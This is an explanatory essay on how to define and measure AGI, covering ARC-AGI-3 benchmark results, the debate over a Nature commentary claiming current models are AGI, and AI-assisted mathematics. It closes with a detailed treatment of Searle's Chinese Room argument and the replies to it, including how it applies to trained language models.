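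Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and stored knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. They scored models on ten abilities, where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, released in 2025, got 57%. It was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics and far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing. The total is out of date, but the individual scores are more informative anyway, because an employer might care very much about memory and not about hearing.

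François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to any definition that relies on performance alone. He argues that developers can give a model skill at a task with enough training data, so a high score may reflect the amount of practice rather than intelligence. Suppose one student reaches a given standard in chess after ten hours and another after a thousand. They may play equally well, but the first learns more efficiently, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests that he designed, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, we can learn little about a model's intelligence from even a perfect bar exam score unless we know how much practice it needed.

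### ARC-AGI-3

A test that measures learning rather than stored skill needs tasks nobody could have prepared for. In March, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple, handmade turn-based games. The player gets no rules, instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. The games avoid language and cultural knowledge because these would favour a system that had read most of the internet. The test also counts the player's actions, so a player that finds a solution only after thousands of random moves scores low.

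At the launch, the foundation reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The human figure means that at least two people without special training had solved each game, not that everyone solved every game.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two leading models of the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Most often, the models identified what a control did but failed to use that to work out how the whole game worked. In one game, the player had to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus had identified that one control turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two and scored zero.

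The models also misidentified the games as ones from their training, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves applying the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level without learning from it, so a win alone did not show that they had worked out the rules. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving, but the next required the player to push and match shapes, and Opus kept to its theory and got no further.

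In July, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished IQ-style test, higher than 99% of people, but only 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve. It would be very surprising for a person to get both scores. This is good evidence that the model's skill at short puzzles with a stated question did not yet extend to working out what the question was.

The gap closed within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later in July, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for it on the same hidden set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up, which uses features that OpenAI offers to its customers, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between calls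 and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard set-up is a little like playing chess with no memory of your earlier thinking except what you wrote on a card. A good player would still win some games, but would waste a lot of effort working out the same things again. On the games it solved in both set-ups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens when the software preserved its reasoning. The run with the best score also cost less than the standard run at maximum effort.

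Which figure to use depends on the comparison. Press coverage often set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% of GPT-5.6, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model had used the standard set-up. In that set-up Astra scored 62.7%, still a large rise in two months. For a comparison with people, the higher score seems fairer, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but the foundation believes that a future AGI should manage in the standard set-up too. Other models also gain from better software. With a harness from the chip company Nvidia, Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

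About 500 members of the public had played the games before the launch. For each level, the foundation took the median number of actions among only the people who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. It kept track of each game in its own compact shorthand, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. The foundation had expected this efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledged that it no longer did.

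Astra was much less efficient than a person by other measures. Its best run cost $18,817. Even if that covered all 135 games, it would come to about $139 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried. Developers also had several months to practise on the public games and anything else they thought similar. The hidden games were new to Astra, but the format may have been familiar, so Chollet's worry about skill gained through extensive practice applies to his own test too.

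OpenAI declared the start of an "AGI era" on the basis of the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web. The foundation disagreed. It had warned before any model came near to passing its test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard in response to the result. It repeated that the games are small, closed worlds with fixed goals in which the same action always has the same effect. Real work is rarely like that. Mike Knoop, one of the foundation's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

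Astra's success didn't depend on one company's methods. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026. Cheaper models can do much worse on the third ARC-AGI test. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on it, after scoring 89% on the first, which isn't interactive.

### The argument that AGI is already here

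Seven months before Astra's release, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that existing models were already AGI. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start with people, whom everybody accepts as generally intelligent. No person can do everything or avoid all mistakes, so general intelligence can't require either. We also credit other people with it without looking inside their heads, by watching what they do, talking to them and letting the evidence build up.

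The authors then apply the same approach to language models. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no human achieves. They held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

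This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains what we observe better than its rivals do. One rival is that models only recombine patterns from their training text. If that were true, they would fail at truly new problems, so every success at one is evidence against it. In February the authors could cite success in many fields. The ARC-AGI-3 results have since strengthened their case on this point.

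They also answer several objections. They argue that models could be intelligent without a body, because we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. They also argue that models could be intelligent even though they act only when asked, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. They accept that models make things up, but reply that people have false memories too and often assert them with confidence. They also accept that models need far more examples than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took one year.

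Some of the best criticism is in the readers' comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story notes that the commentary first defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later sets aside tasks that involve moving a body. The radio alien may well be intelligent, but it wouldn't meet that definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related point that the commentary switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. A reader can accept that current models are intelligent in a broad range of fields and still doubt that they match the whole range of human abilities.

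The chess example has a similar weakness. It works if intelligence means the level someone has reached, but by Chollet's definition the player who needed one year is more intelligent. The example assumes the opposite without arguing for it. The reply about false memories is incomplete because it addresses whether people make mistakes, but not which mistakes they make. One commenter observes that a philosophy professor can usually tell you the limits of her knowledge, while a model's errors are hard to foresee. Similarly, the questions on Spain's medical exams that were hard for models differed from those that were hard for people.

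The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that good behaviour is not enough to show intelligence, because a sufficiently large look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, would behave perfectly and have no intelligence at all. An inference from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, so it has to take account of everything we know. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer in roughly the way our own would. We know that engineers built the model to produce such answers, so the same answer from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough unless you know that someone has been filling the shelves with convincing fakes.

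Maudlin is right that origins matter to the inference, but how much they matter depends on what we are trying to infer. How engineers built a model is highly relevant to whether it thinks as we do, but its record on new tasks is more relevant to whether it will cope with another one. Once the model wins games that nobody had shown it, a stored table of replies is no longer a serious rival explanation. AGI in the sense of broad ability requires only that a model can cope with new tasks, not that it thinks as we do.

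Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks the method is circular because engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought. Using that appearance as evidence of thought means testing a model on what its makers designed it to fake. He would say that a model which passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. Saying that it does know the law, in his view, adds something the exam can't show and encourages people to trust the model in matters that need discernment, such as comforting the lonely.

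Salvaggio's objection is strong against evidence from conversation, where success means resembling a human. It has much less force against evidence from tasks such as unfamiliar games, which a player can't win by sounding thoughtful. He accepts this for programming, since code either runs or it doesn't, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. That concession seems to cover games and proofs too. He also holds that a model's powers come from language and from the user's own prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a test that has no instructions. The rest of his argument is about minds and misplaced trust, and it could be entirely correct without the models being any less able.

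### Uneven ability and lasting learning

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, another reply to the *Nature* commentary, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept the emphasis on ability but say that the models don't have enough of it. They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that accumulating benchmark results can't establish this. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but they differed in a way that easy cases alone would have hidden. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models kept giving confident answers.

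They also wrote that models struggle with novelty and with long chains of reasoning, but the results of autumn 2026 have weakened both claims. Todd's list of weaknesses, from early in the year, is also partly outdated. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation, but OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra on a demanding test of computer use. Specific examples of what AI can't do soon stop being true, so an argument that depends on them will need constant revision.

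The unevenness itself has persisted. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, and its successor, Astra, scored 62.7%. Yet both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 on some of the firm's other tests, including one of customer support in banking. We wouldn't expect a person who suddenly became brilliant at unfamiliar games to get worse at answering customers.

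Models can also have trouble with simple tasks. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test called Humanity's First Exam. According to *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026), it checks whether models answer easy questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly reworded. Ordinary benchmarks can miss inconsistency because they score average performance. A clerk who gets a simple form wrong one time in twenty may be more trouble than one who can't do it at all, because someone has to check every form to find the errors.

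Todd regards limited learning from experience as one of the main gaps between models and people. When Astra works out the rules of a game, the knowledge exists only in its working text and notes. Training fixed the numbers inside the network, and playing the game doesn't change them. If the software discards the text, Astra will start the same game tomorrow as a beginner. A new employee, by contrast, gradually learns how the office works, which clients need careful handling and what went wrong last year.

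Software can make up for part of this. OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep notes during long programming jobs and to search its earlier work, and the two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much good memory can add. But searchable notes aren't quite the same as experience. The model has to realise that a past episode is relevant before it can look it up, and keeping notes on past attempts doesn't make the next one more fluent, as practice does for a surgeon or a pianist. Developers can retrain the network on what it has done, though that is a separate and expensive process. These limits hardly matter for translating a leaflet, but they matter a great deal for managing a long project.

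Training itself also takes vastly more text than any child hears. Researchers often describe a model's prediction error, L, with a formula of the form

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. Dwarkesh considers whether sheer size could close the gap with people, given that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a leading model perhaps 5 trillion adjustable values. The formula gives little reason for hope. Its terms add, so enlarging the network removes only the middle one and leaves the error that comes from limited text. With the constants from DeepMind's well-known Chinchilla study, a model that already had the best balance of size and text could, if it became infinitely large, reach the same error with roughly a ninth of the text. Children manage with a far smaller fraction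 than that. Better training methods might change the formula, but larger networks alone probably won't give models a child's efficiency.

### New mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence about whether models can do more than recall answers, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. When OpenAI released Astra, it published two results about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result concerns unusually large gaps, where Astra improved a term that had not changed for more than 80 years.

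In the summer, AI also disproved the general Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. The essay *what ai scores while we can still keep score* relates this result to a proposed test for superhuman ability. To pass, an AI must pose questions that no human expert can answer but whose answers are easy to check once revealed. The disproof seems to fit that description, at least within mathematics.

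Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier proofs of this kind. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the models were mainly searching through existing techniques and recombining them quickly, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. Obscurity can't explain the newer results, because specialists had worked on prime gaps and the Jacobian conjecture for decades. The models may still be recombining existing techniques, but human mathematicians also build most proofs from techniques they have learned. A model that finds a combination experts had missed for 80 years is not repeating a memorized answer, even if every part of the proof was familiar.

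Published breakthroughs give a flattering picture, because companies have little reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve. A fixed set of problems corrects for this. First Proof is a collection of research-level questions for testing AI. In June, three months before Astra's release, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions in the second batch basically right. Although that would be a poor score for a calculator, it would be remarkable for a mathematician working outside a narrow speciality.

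These results come close to the top tier of the *Nature* commentary, which did not claim in February that any model had reached it. They also show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because a computer can check many mathematical answers automatically, which suits the way developers train models. Few offices can check work that way. Astra mistook its own set-up error for a discovery in the pilot experiment for Epoch, in the same autumn as its work on prime gaps.

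## Searle's Chinese Room argument

New theorems are evidence of what a model can do. John Searle asked whether running a program is ever enough to produce understanding, and he thought the answer did not depend on how capable programs became. When he published the Chinese Room argument in 1980, his main example was Roger Schank's restaurant program.

### The man in the room

Besides the story of the burnt hamburger, Schank's program could handle one in which the customer was very pleased with his hamburger and left a large tip. If asked whether the customer had eaten the hamburger, the program would answer yes. To test the claim that the program understood such stories, Searle imagined himself in the computer's place. He reasoned that if a theory says minds work in a certain way, we should ask what it would be like if our own minds worked that way.

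Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they send a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the first batch is a "script", Schank's name for stored knowledge about things like restaurant visits. The second is a story, and the third is questions about it. The symbols he hands back are the answers, and the English rules are the program.

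The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers match a native speaker's and, judged from outside, are as good as his English ones. But while he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, he knows only which shapes the rules pair together in the Chinese one.

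Searle concludes that he would understand no Chinese, and that Schank's computer understands no stories, because the computer has nothing he lacks. He says the same would hold for "any formal program you like". He also rejects the claim that the program explains how people understand stories. The program runs perfectly in the room without producing any understanding, so running it can't be sufficient for understanding. He grants that running a program might be part of what people do when they understand a story, but sees no reason to believe it.

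### Two formal versions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the argument into a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it has a false consequence:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese by doing so.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

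The word "any" means that one counterexample is enough. A supporter of strong AI can't object that a man with a rulebook is very different from an electronic computer, because under the theory only the program matters, not what runs it.

Searle later offered an argument from three premises, which is meant to explain why running a program isn't enough. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, calls them axioms:

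1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone doesn't amount to semantics and isn't enough to produce it.
4. So programs alone don't amount to minds and aren't enough to produce them.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what they mean. "When this shape follows that one, write this third shape" is a syntactic rule. Someone can follow it without knowing whether the shapes mean "hamburger" or "Tuesday". A thought, by contrast, has content, which means it is about something, such as the last presidential election. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that does not refer specifically to intending to do something.

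A printed sentence can be about an election too, but Searle says it gets this property from the people who write and read it. He calls this derived intentionality and thinks a computer's output has only this kind. Suppose that in the room he treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves. Someone looking through the window might read them as stock market predictions. He argues that the symbols don't determine which reading is correct, so their meaning has to come from somewhere else.

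The thought experiment also targets two general theories of mind, as Larry Hauser explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. One is behaviourism, which holds that acting intelligently is enough to be intelligent. The other is the form of functionalism that treats mental processes as computations. The man in the room behaves the right way and performs the right computations. If he still doesn't understand Chinese, neither theory gives a sufficient condition for understanding.

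Functionalists had thought it an advantage of their theory that an alien without neurons could feel pain if something else in its body played the same role. Critics pointed out that something much stranger than an alien might play that role. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China phoning one another in the same pattern as neurons trigger one another in a brain. Many people find it hard to believe that the country would then be in pain even if nobody in it was, and Searle's argument relies on a similar reaction.

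### Could something other than the man understand?

The most common objection is the systems reply, which targets the second step of the reductio. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say that the whole system does. They compare him to a computer's processor, because he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and his scratch paper.

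Searle replies that the man could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese either. Stevan Harnad, who defends the argument, makes the same inference when he summarises it in *Searle's Chinese Room Argument* (2005): Searle doesn't understand Chinese, so neither does the computer.

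Critics reject this inference because something can go on inside a person without being something the person can do or knows about. The philosopher Jack Copeland's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is catching a cricket ball. Part of a fielder's brain may solve difficult equations to predict where the ball will land, though the fielder couldn't solve them on paper. Similarly, part of the man who has memorised the rules might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

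Searle anticipated this reply. He says that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". But that is how the Chinese looks to the English speaker, and the dispute is about whether the other part knows more than he does. Searle also warns that if a program with inputs and outputs is enough for understanding, we'll have to say that stomachs understand, since we can describe digestion as information processing. This isn't a serious problem for supporters of strong AI, because they say that only the right program produces understanding, and nobody has shown that a stomach runs a program for Chinese.

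Searle hasn't shown that the whole system lacks understanding, and his critics have given no independent reason to think it has any. This is worse for Searle, because he claimed to have a "simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI.

The virtual mind reply instead challenges the first step, that the system running the program must be the one that understands. Its supporters say that strong AI needs only the weaker claim that running the program creates a mind, which needn't be the man's or the system's. For example, a games console can produce one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English, though the console itself can't be both clever and stupid.

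David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, develops this reply by imagining that people outside the room ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would fit the life story the program supplies, not Searle's. A program might also answer in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny in each language that it knows the other. If anyone understands these conversations, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether anyone does.

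The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise from someone's work without affecting that person's consciousness, but Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered the virtual mind reply. Cole's argument is a strong objection to Searle's inference, but it only identifies who would understand if there were any understanding, without showing that there is any.

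### Is a running program only syntax?

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a parody about baking to attack the premise that programs are purely formal. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because, although a recipe in a drawer does nothing, a cook who follows it changes the flour and butter. Likewise, as Daniel Dennett notes, a program lying on a shelf can't even add. But strong AI is a claim about programs running on computers, where some voltages physically cause others.

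Searle agrees that computers have physical powers, such as giving off heat and making a humming noise. But he says that supporters of strong AI can't appeal to such powers, because they think the physical medium is irrelevant. On their view, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program. Searle argues that the abstract program has no physical powers, and that anyone who appeals to the hardware's powers instead has given up strong AI.

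Functionalists can take a third option and say that understanding comes from the pattern of causes and effects that all machines running a given program share at some level of description, whether they are made of silicon or beer cans. That pattern is neither an abstract text nor a special property of silicon. It also limits how freely we can interpret a system as running a program. Searle later argued that even the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor under a suitable interpretation. Block and others answered that a computer, unlike a wall, is organised so that different input would have changed what it did in a predictable way.

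The parody doesn't show that computers can understand, though. A cook who follows a cake recipe with sand won't get a cake, and Searle thinks computers are likewise made of the wrong material for understanding. He notes that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet and a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza. But some simulations do what the original does. A simulated calculator, for example, gives a real answer to 2 + 2. Searle would say that the "4" on the screen means nothing to the computer, but that is true of an ordinary calculator too. The premise that programs are formal doesn't settle whether understanding is more like digestion, which needs particular materials, or more like calculation, which doesn't.

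### Robots and artificial neurons

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a program sealed in a room wouldn't understand Chinese. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or eaten one, so they suggest putting the computer in a robot with cameras, arms and legs to connect its symbols to the things they stand for.

Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this, so to him they are just more symbols. He also points out that accepting the robot reply means giving up strong AI as he defined it, because the reply requires causal relations with the world in addition to a program.

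He is right about that, but someone who only wants to know whether machines can understand may be happy to give it up. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made this reply in 1980, argued that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that another kind might work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the robot smashed much of Tokyo while Searle obliviously followed his instructions, he wouldn't be guilty of the damage. If the robot's actions aren't his, any understanding it has needn't be his either.

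The robot reply fits with theories that meaning depends on causes. Roughly, an internal state represents kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows someone else. If thoughts get their content in a similar way, a computer's states could be about something without anyone interpreting them. Searle doesn't accept these theories. He holds that a mental state can have intentionality of its own only if it could become conscious.

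The brain simulator reply more directly attacks the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics. Its proponents imagine a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. They argue that if the speaker understands the story, the program must too. Searle answers by imagining a man who operates a huge set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, and rules tell the man which valves to turn. The right Chinese answers come out at the end, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

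In the original story, Searle could appeal to what he would know from his own experience, that the Chinese meant nothing to him. He can't do that for the pipes, so he relies on our feeling that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands.

A thought experiment about gradual replacement further challenges Searle's view. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Otto one at a time with artificial ones that affect their neighbours exactly as the old ones did, so that he talks and behaves just as before. As the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out, Searle's view seems to imply that Otto would keep speaking but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". When would that happen, and would Otto notice? If he did, he couldn't tell anyone, because the artificial neurons would make him say whatever he would have said with his original ones.

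Searle could accept this result without contradicting himself, though it is hard to believe. But the thought experiment gives only limited support to strong AI, because the artificial neurons do more than run a program: they release real chemicals and control a living body. The thought experiment also has little bearing on language models, which are not cell-by-cell copies of a brain.

### Can we trust the intuition?

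We judge whether other people understand Chinese by how they behave. Supporters of the other minds reply conclude that we should judge a computer the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He thinks we must be attributing more than computation and output, because these can occur without any mental state.

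That answer is too quick, because whether computers think just is a question about other minds, as Hauser says in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Searle attributes mental states to dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. But he says that Martians with a different chemistry might also have minds, and calls this an empirical question. If Martians arrived and talked to us, it isn't clear what observation could answer it, since their behaviour wouldn't be enough and their chemistry wouldn't be like ours.

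Some critics add that if a creature could behave exactly like us without understanding anything, natural selection couldn't have favoured understanding, because predators and mates respond only to behaviour. Searle can reasonably reply that understanding may be how brains produce the behaviour, even if some other mechanism could produce it too. Similarly, evolution favoured wings because they allow flight, even though helicopters fly without flapping wings.

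The most general criticism is that our intuitions about the room are unreliable. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, illustrate this with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone aren't enough for luminance. It concludes that electricity and magnetism aren't enough for light. Someone might support this by waving a magnet in a dark room and observing that the room stays dark. But light is an electromagnetic wave, and the waving magnet also produces electromagnetic waves. They are invisible because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

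The two philosophers agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they object to his premise that syntax can never be enough for semantics. They say this premise carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, so he can't assume it without begging the question. Searle answers that the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and formal symbols have none, apart from leading to the next step of the program. But a running program does have physical effects, so his answer brings back the dispute about recipes.

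Scale is another reason for caution. Searle later imagined a gymnasium full of people who do the work of a neural network and understand no Chinese. Churchland and Churchland calculated that a fair simulation of a brain would take the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. No one has reliable intuitions about what such a system could do. Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat. Their intuition is as strong as Searle's, and we know it is wrong. But anyone who dismisses Searle's intuition for this reason should be equally wary of the feeling that a fluent chatbot must understand what it says.

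### When the rulebook is a trained network

A language model's rules come from training, unlike Schank's scripts. The American journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that this difference defeats Searle's argument.

During training, a language model builds a map in which each word corresponds to a long list of numbers. A simple version could be a graph that places animals by lethality and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The model's map has thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together, with "shoe" nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright says that this gives the model a semantics, which Searle's rulebook lacked. Someone could object that the map relates words only to other words. Wright answers that many models can now take images as well, so they can recognise an apple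 through a phone's camera and suggest a dessert to make with it.

In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues more cautiously that the Chinese Room, unlike some thought experiments, depends partly on the technology it describes. Whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one is the same moral problem if the trolley is a self-driving car. But Kim thinks the Chinese Room gets much of its force from a particular picture of a computer, in which someone else has written fixed rules for separate symbols, and the person applying them doesn't know what the symbols are about. Trained networks differ from this picture in both respects. They develop internal relations between words that reflect relations in the world, and there is some evidence that they can report on their own internal states. Kim concludes that the old picture is no longer a good reason to deny that models understand,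 but not that Searle was wrong or that models do understand.

Searle had considered neural networks by 1990 and thought his argument covered them. Many parts of a network work at the same time, but a single processor can do the same calculations one after another, so the man in the room could run a language model by hand. He would look up a list of numbers for each Chinese symbol, multiply them by the numbers in the rulebook, add up the results and continue until he had a probability for every possible next symbol. With a trillion numbers in the rulebook and one multiplication a second, he would need more than 30,000 years for each token. He would still have no idea what a hamburger was. The map that puts "tiger" near "rattlesnake" would be a long list of numbers to him. The camera wouldn't help, because its images would also reach him as numbers, as they did inside the robot.

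Training therefore doesn't weaken Searle's reductio. His claim was about every program, and a trained network on a digital computer is a program in his sense, however its weights were set. Churchland and Churchland disagreed because they thought a network transforms patterns of activity instead of following rules for symbols. The two kinds of system do work differently, but the man in the room can carry out either kind of calculation without learning Chinese.

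The systems reply is more convincing for a language model than for Schank's program, because training gives the model a large, organised structure that affects every answer and that the man never sees as a whole. Schank's program consisted of a few facts about restaurants and rules for using them, so it was hard to say what in the room might understand a story. Training may also help answer the objection that meaning needs the right history. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that states of a system get genuine content partly through learning. A language model learns, unlike Schank's program, though philosophers dispute whether text provides the right kind of history.

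Kim divides understanding into three dimensions: how well a system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has conscious experience. Kim rates the Chinese Room near zero on the first two and high on experience, because the man is conscious. These ratings aren't quite fair to Searle. The man is conscious of the room and his rules, but not of any meaning in the Chinese. And a rulebook that could answer any question in flawless Chinese would have to reflect a great deal about the world. Kim's low rating fits Schank's program much better than the perfect program Searle asks us to imagine.

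### Why exams can't settle the question

Searle assumes from the start that the man in the room gives answers no one can tell from a native speaker's, and says that the man still understands no Chinese. A language model that passes the bar exam has done less than Searle assumed, and a model with full marks on every exam would only match the program in his story. Better scores therefore can't refute him, and they have made one objection to his argument much weaker. In 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment as science fiction because a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was so far beyond existing technology.

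Poor exam scores don't support Searle's argument either. A model that fails isn't the perfect program in his thought experiment, so its failure isn't evidence about whether that program would understand Chinese.

High exam scores could establish strong AI if passing a suitable test were enough for having a mind. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, Searle listed this idea among the claims of the view he opposed, with the Turing test as the suitable test. The Chinese Room is meant to be a counterexample to this idea, so anyone who cites exam results against Searle is assuming what he denies. Asking the model whether it understands doesn't settle the question either, because the man in the room could hand out a yes or a no without knowing what it meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and then, when asked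 about Searle's argument, that it didn't truly understand meaning.

Searle's argument also doesn't prove that language models lack understanding. Hauser points out that "strong AI" can mean that computers really think, or that thinking is nothing but computation. Even if the Chinese Room refutes the second claim, the first could still be true, because thinking might require something besides computation that computers also have. Searle considered whether a computer's hardware might give off consciousness as it gives off heat. He thought the idea scientifically "out of the question", but said his argument wasn't meant to refute it. To conclude that a particular model understands nothing, we would also need his view that brains do something computers don't, and he never says which of the brain's powers matter.

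The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt drew a related distinction in 2002. "Logical strong AI" is the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They accept that Searle refuted it. "Empirical strong AI" is the thesis that someone can program a computer to satisfy our ordinary criteria for understanding, and they think the evidence for it is overwhelming. They say understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because we can inspect how the machine works. They insist on a definition of "understand" that specifies what would count as evidence, so that the claim can be tested. Under such a definition, exam results can count as evidence, though they would need support from other tests. But Searle could accept the whole empirical thesis and still hold that the computer has no idea what its words mean.

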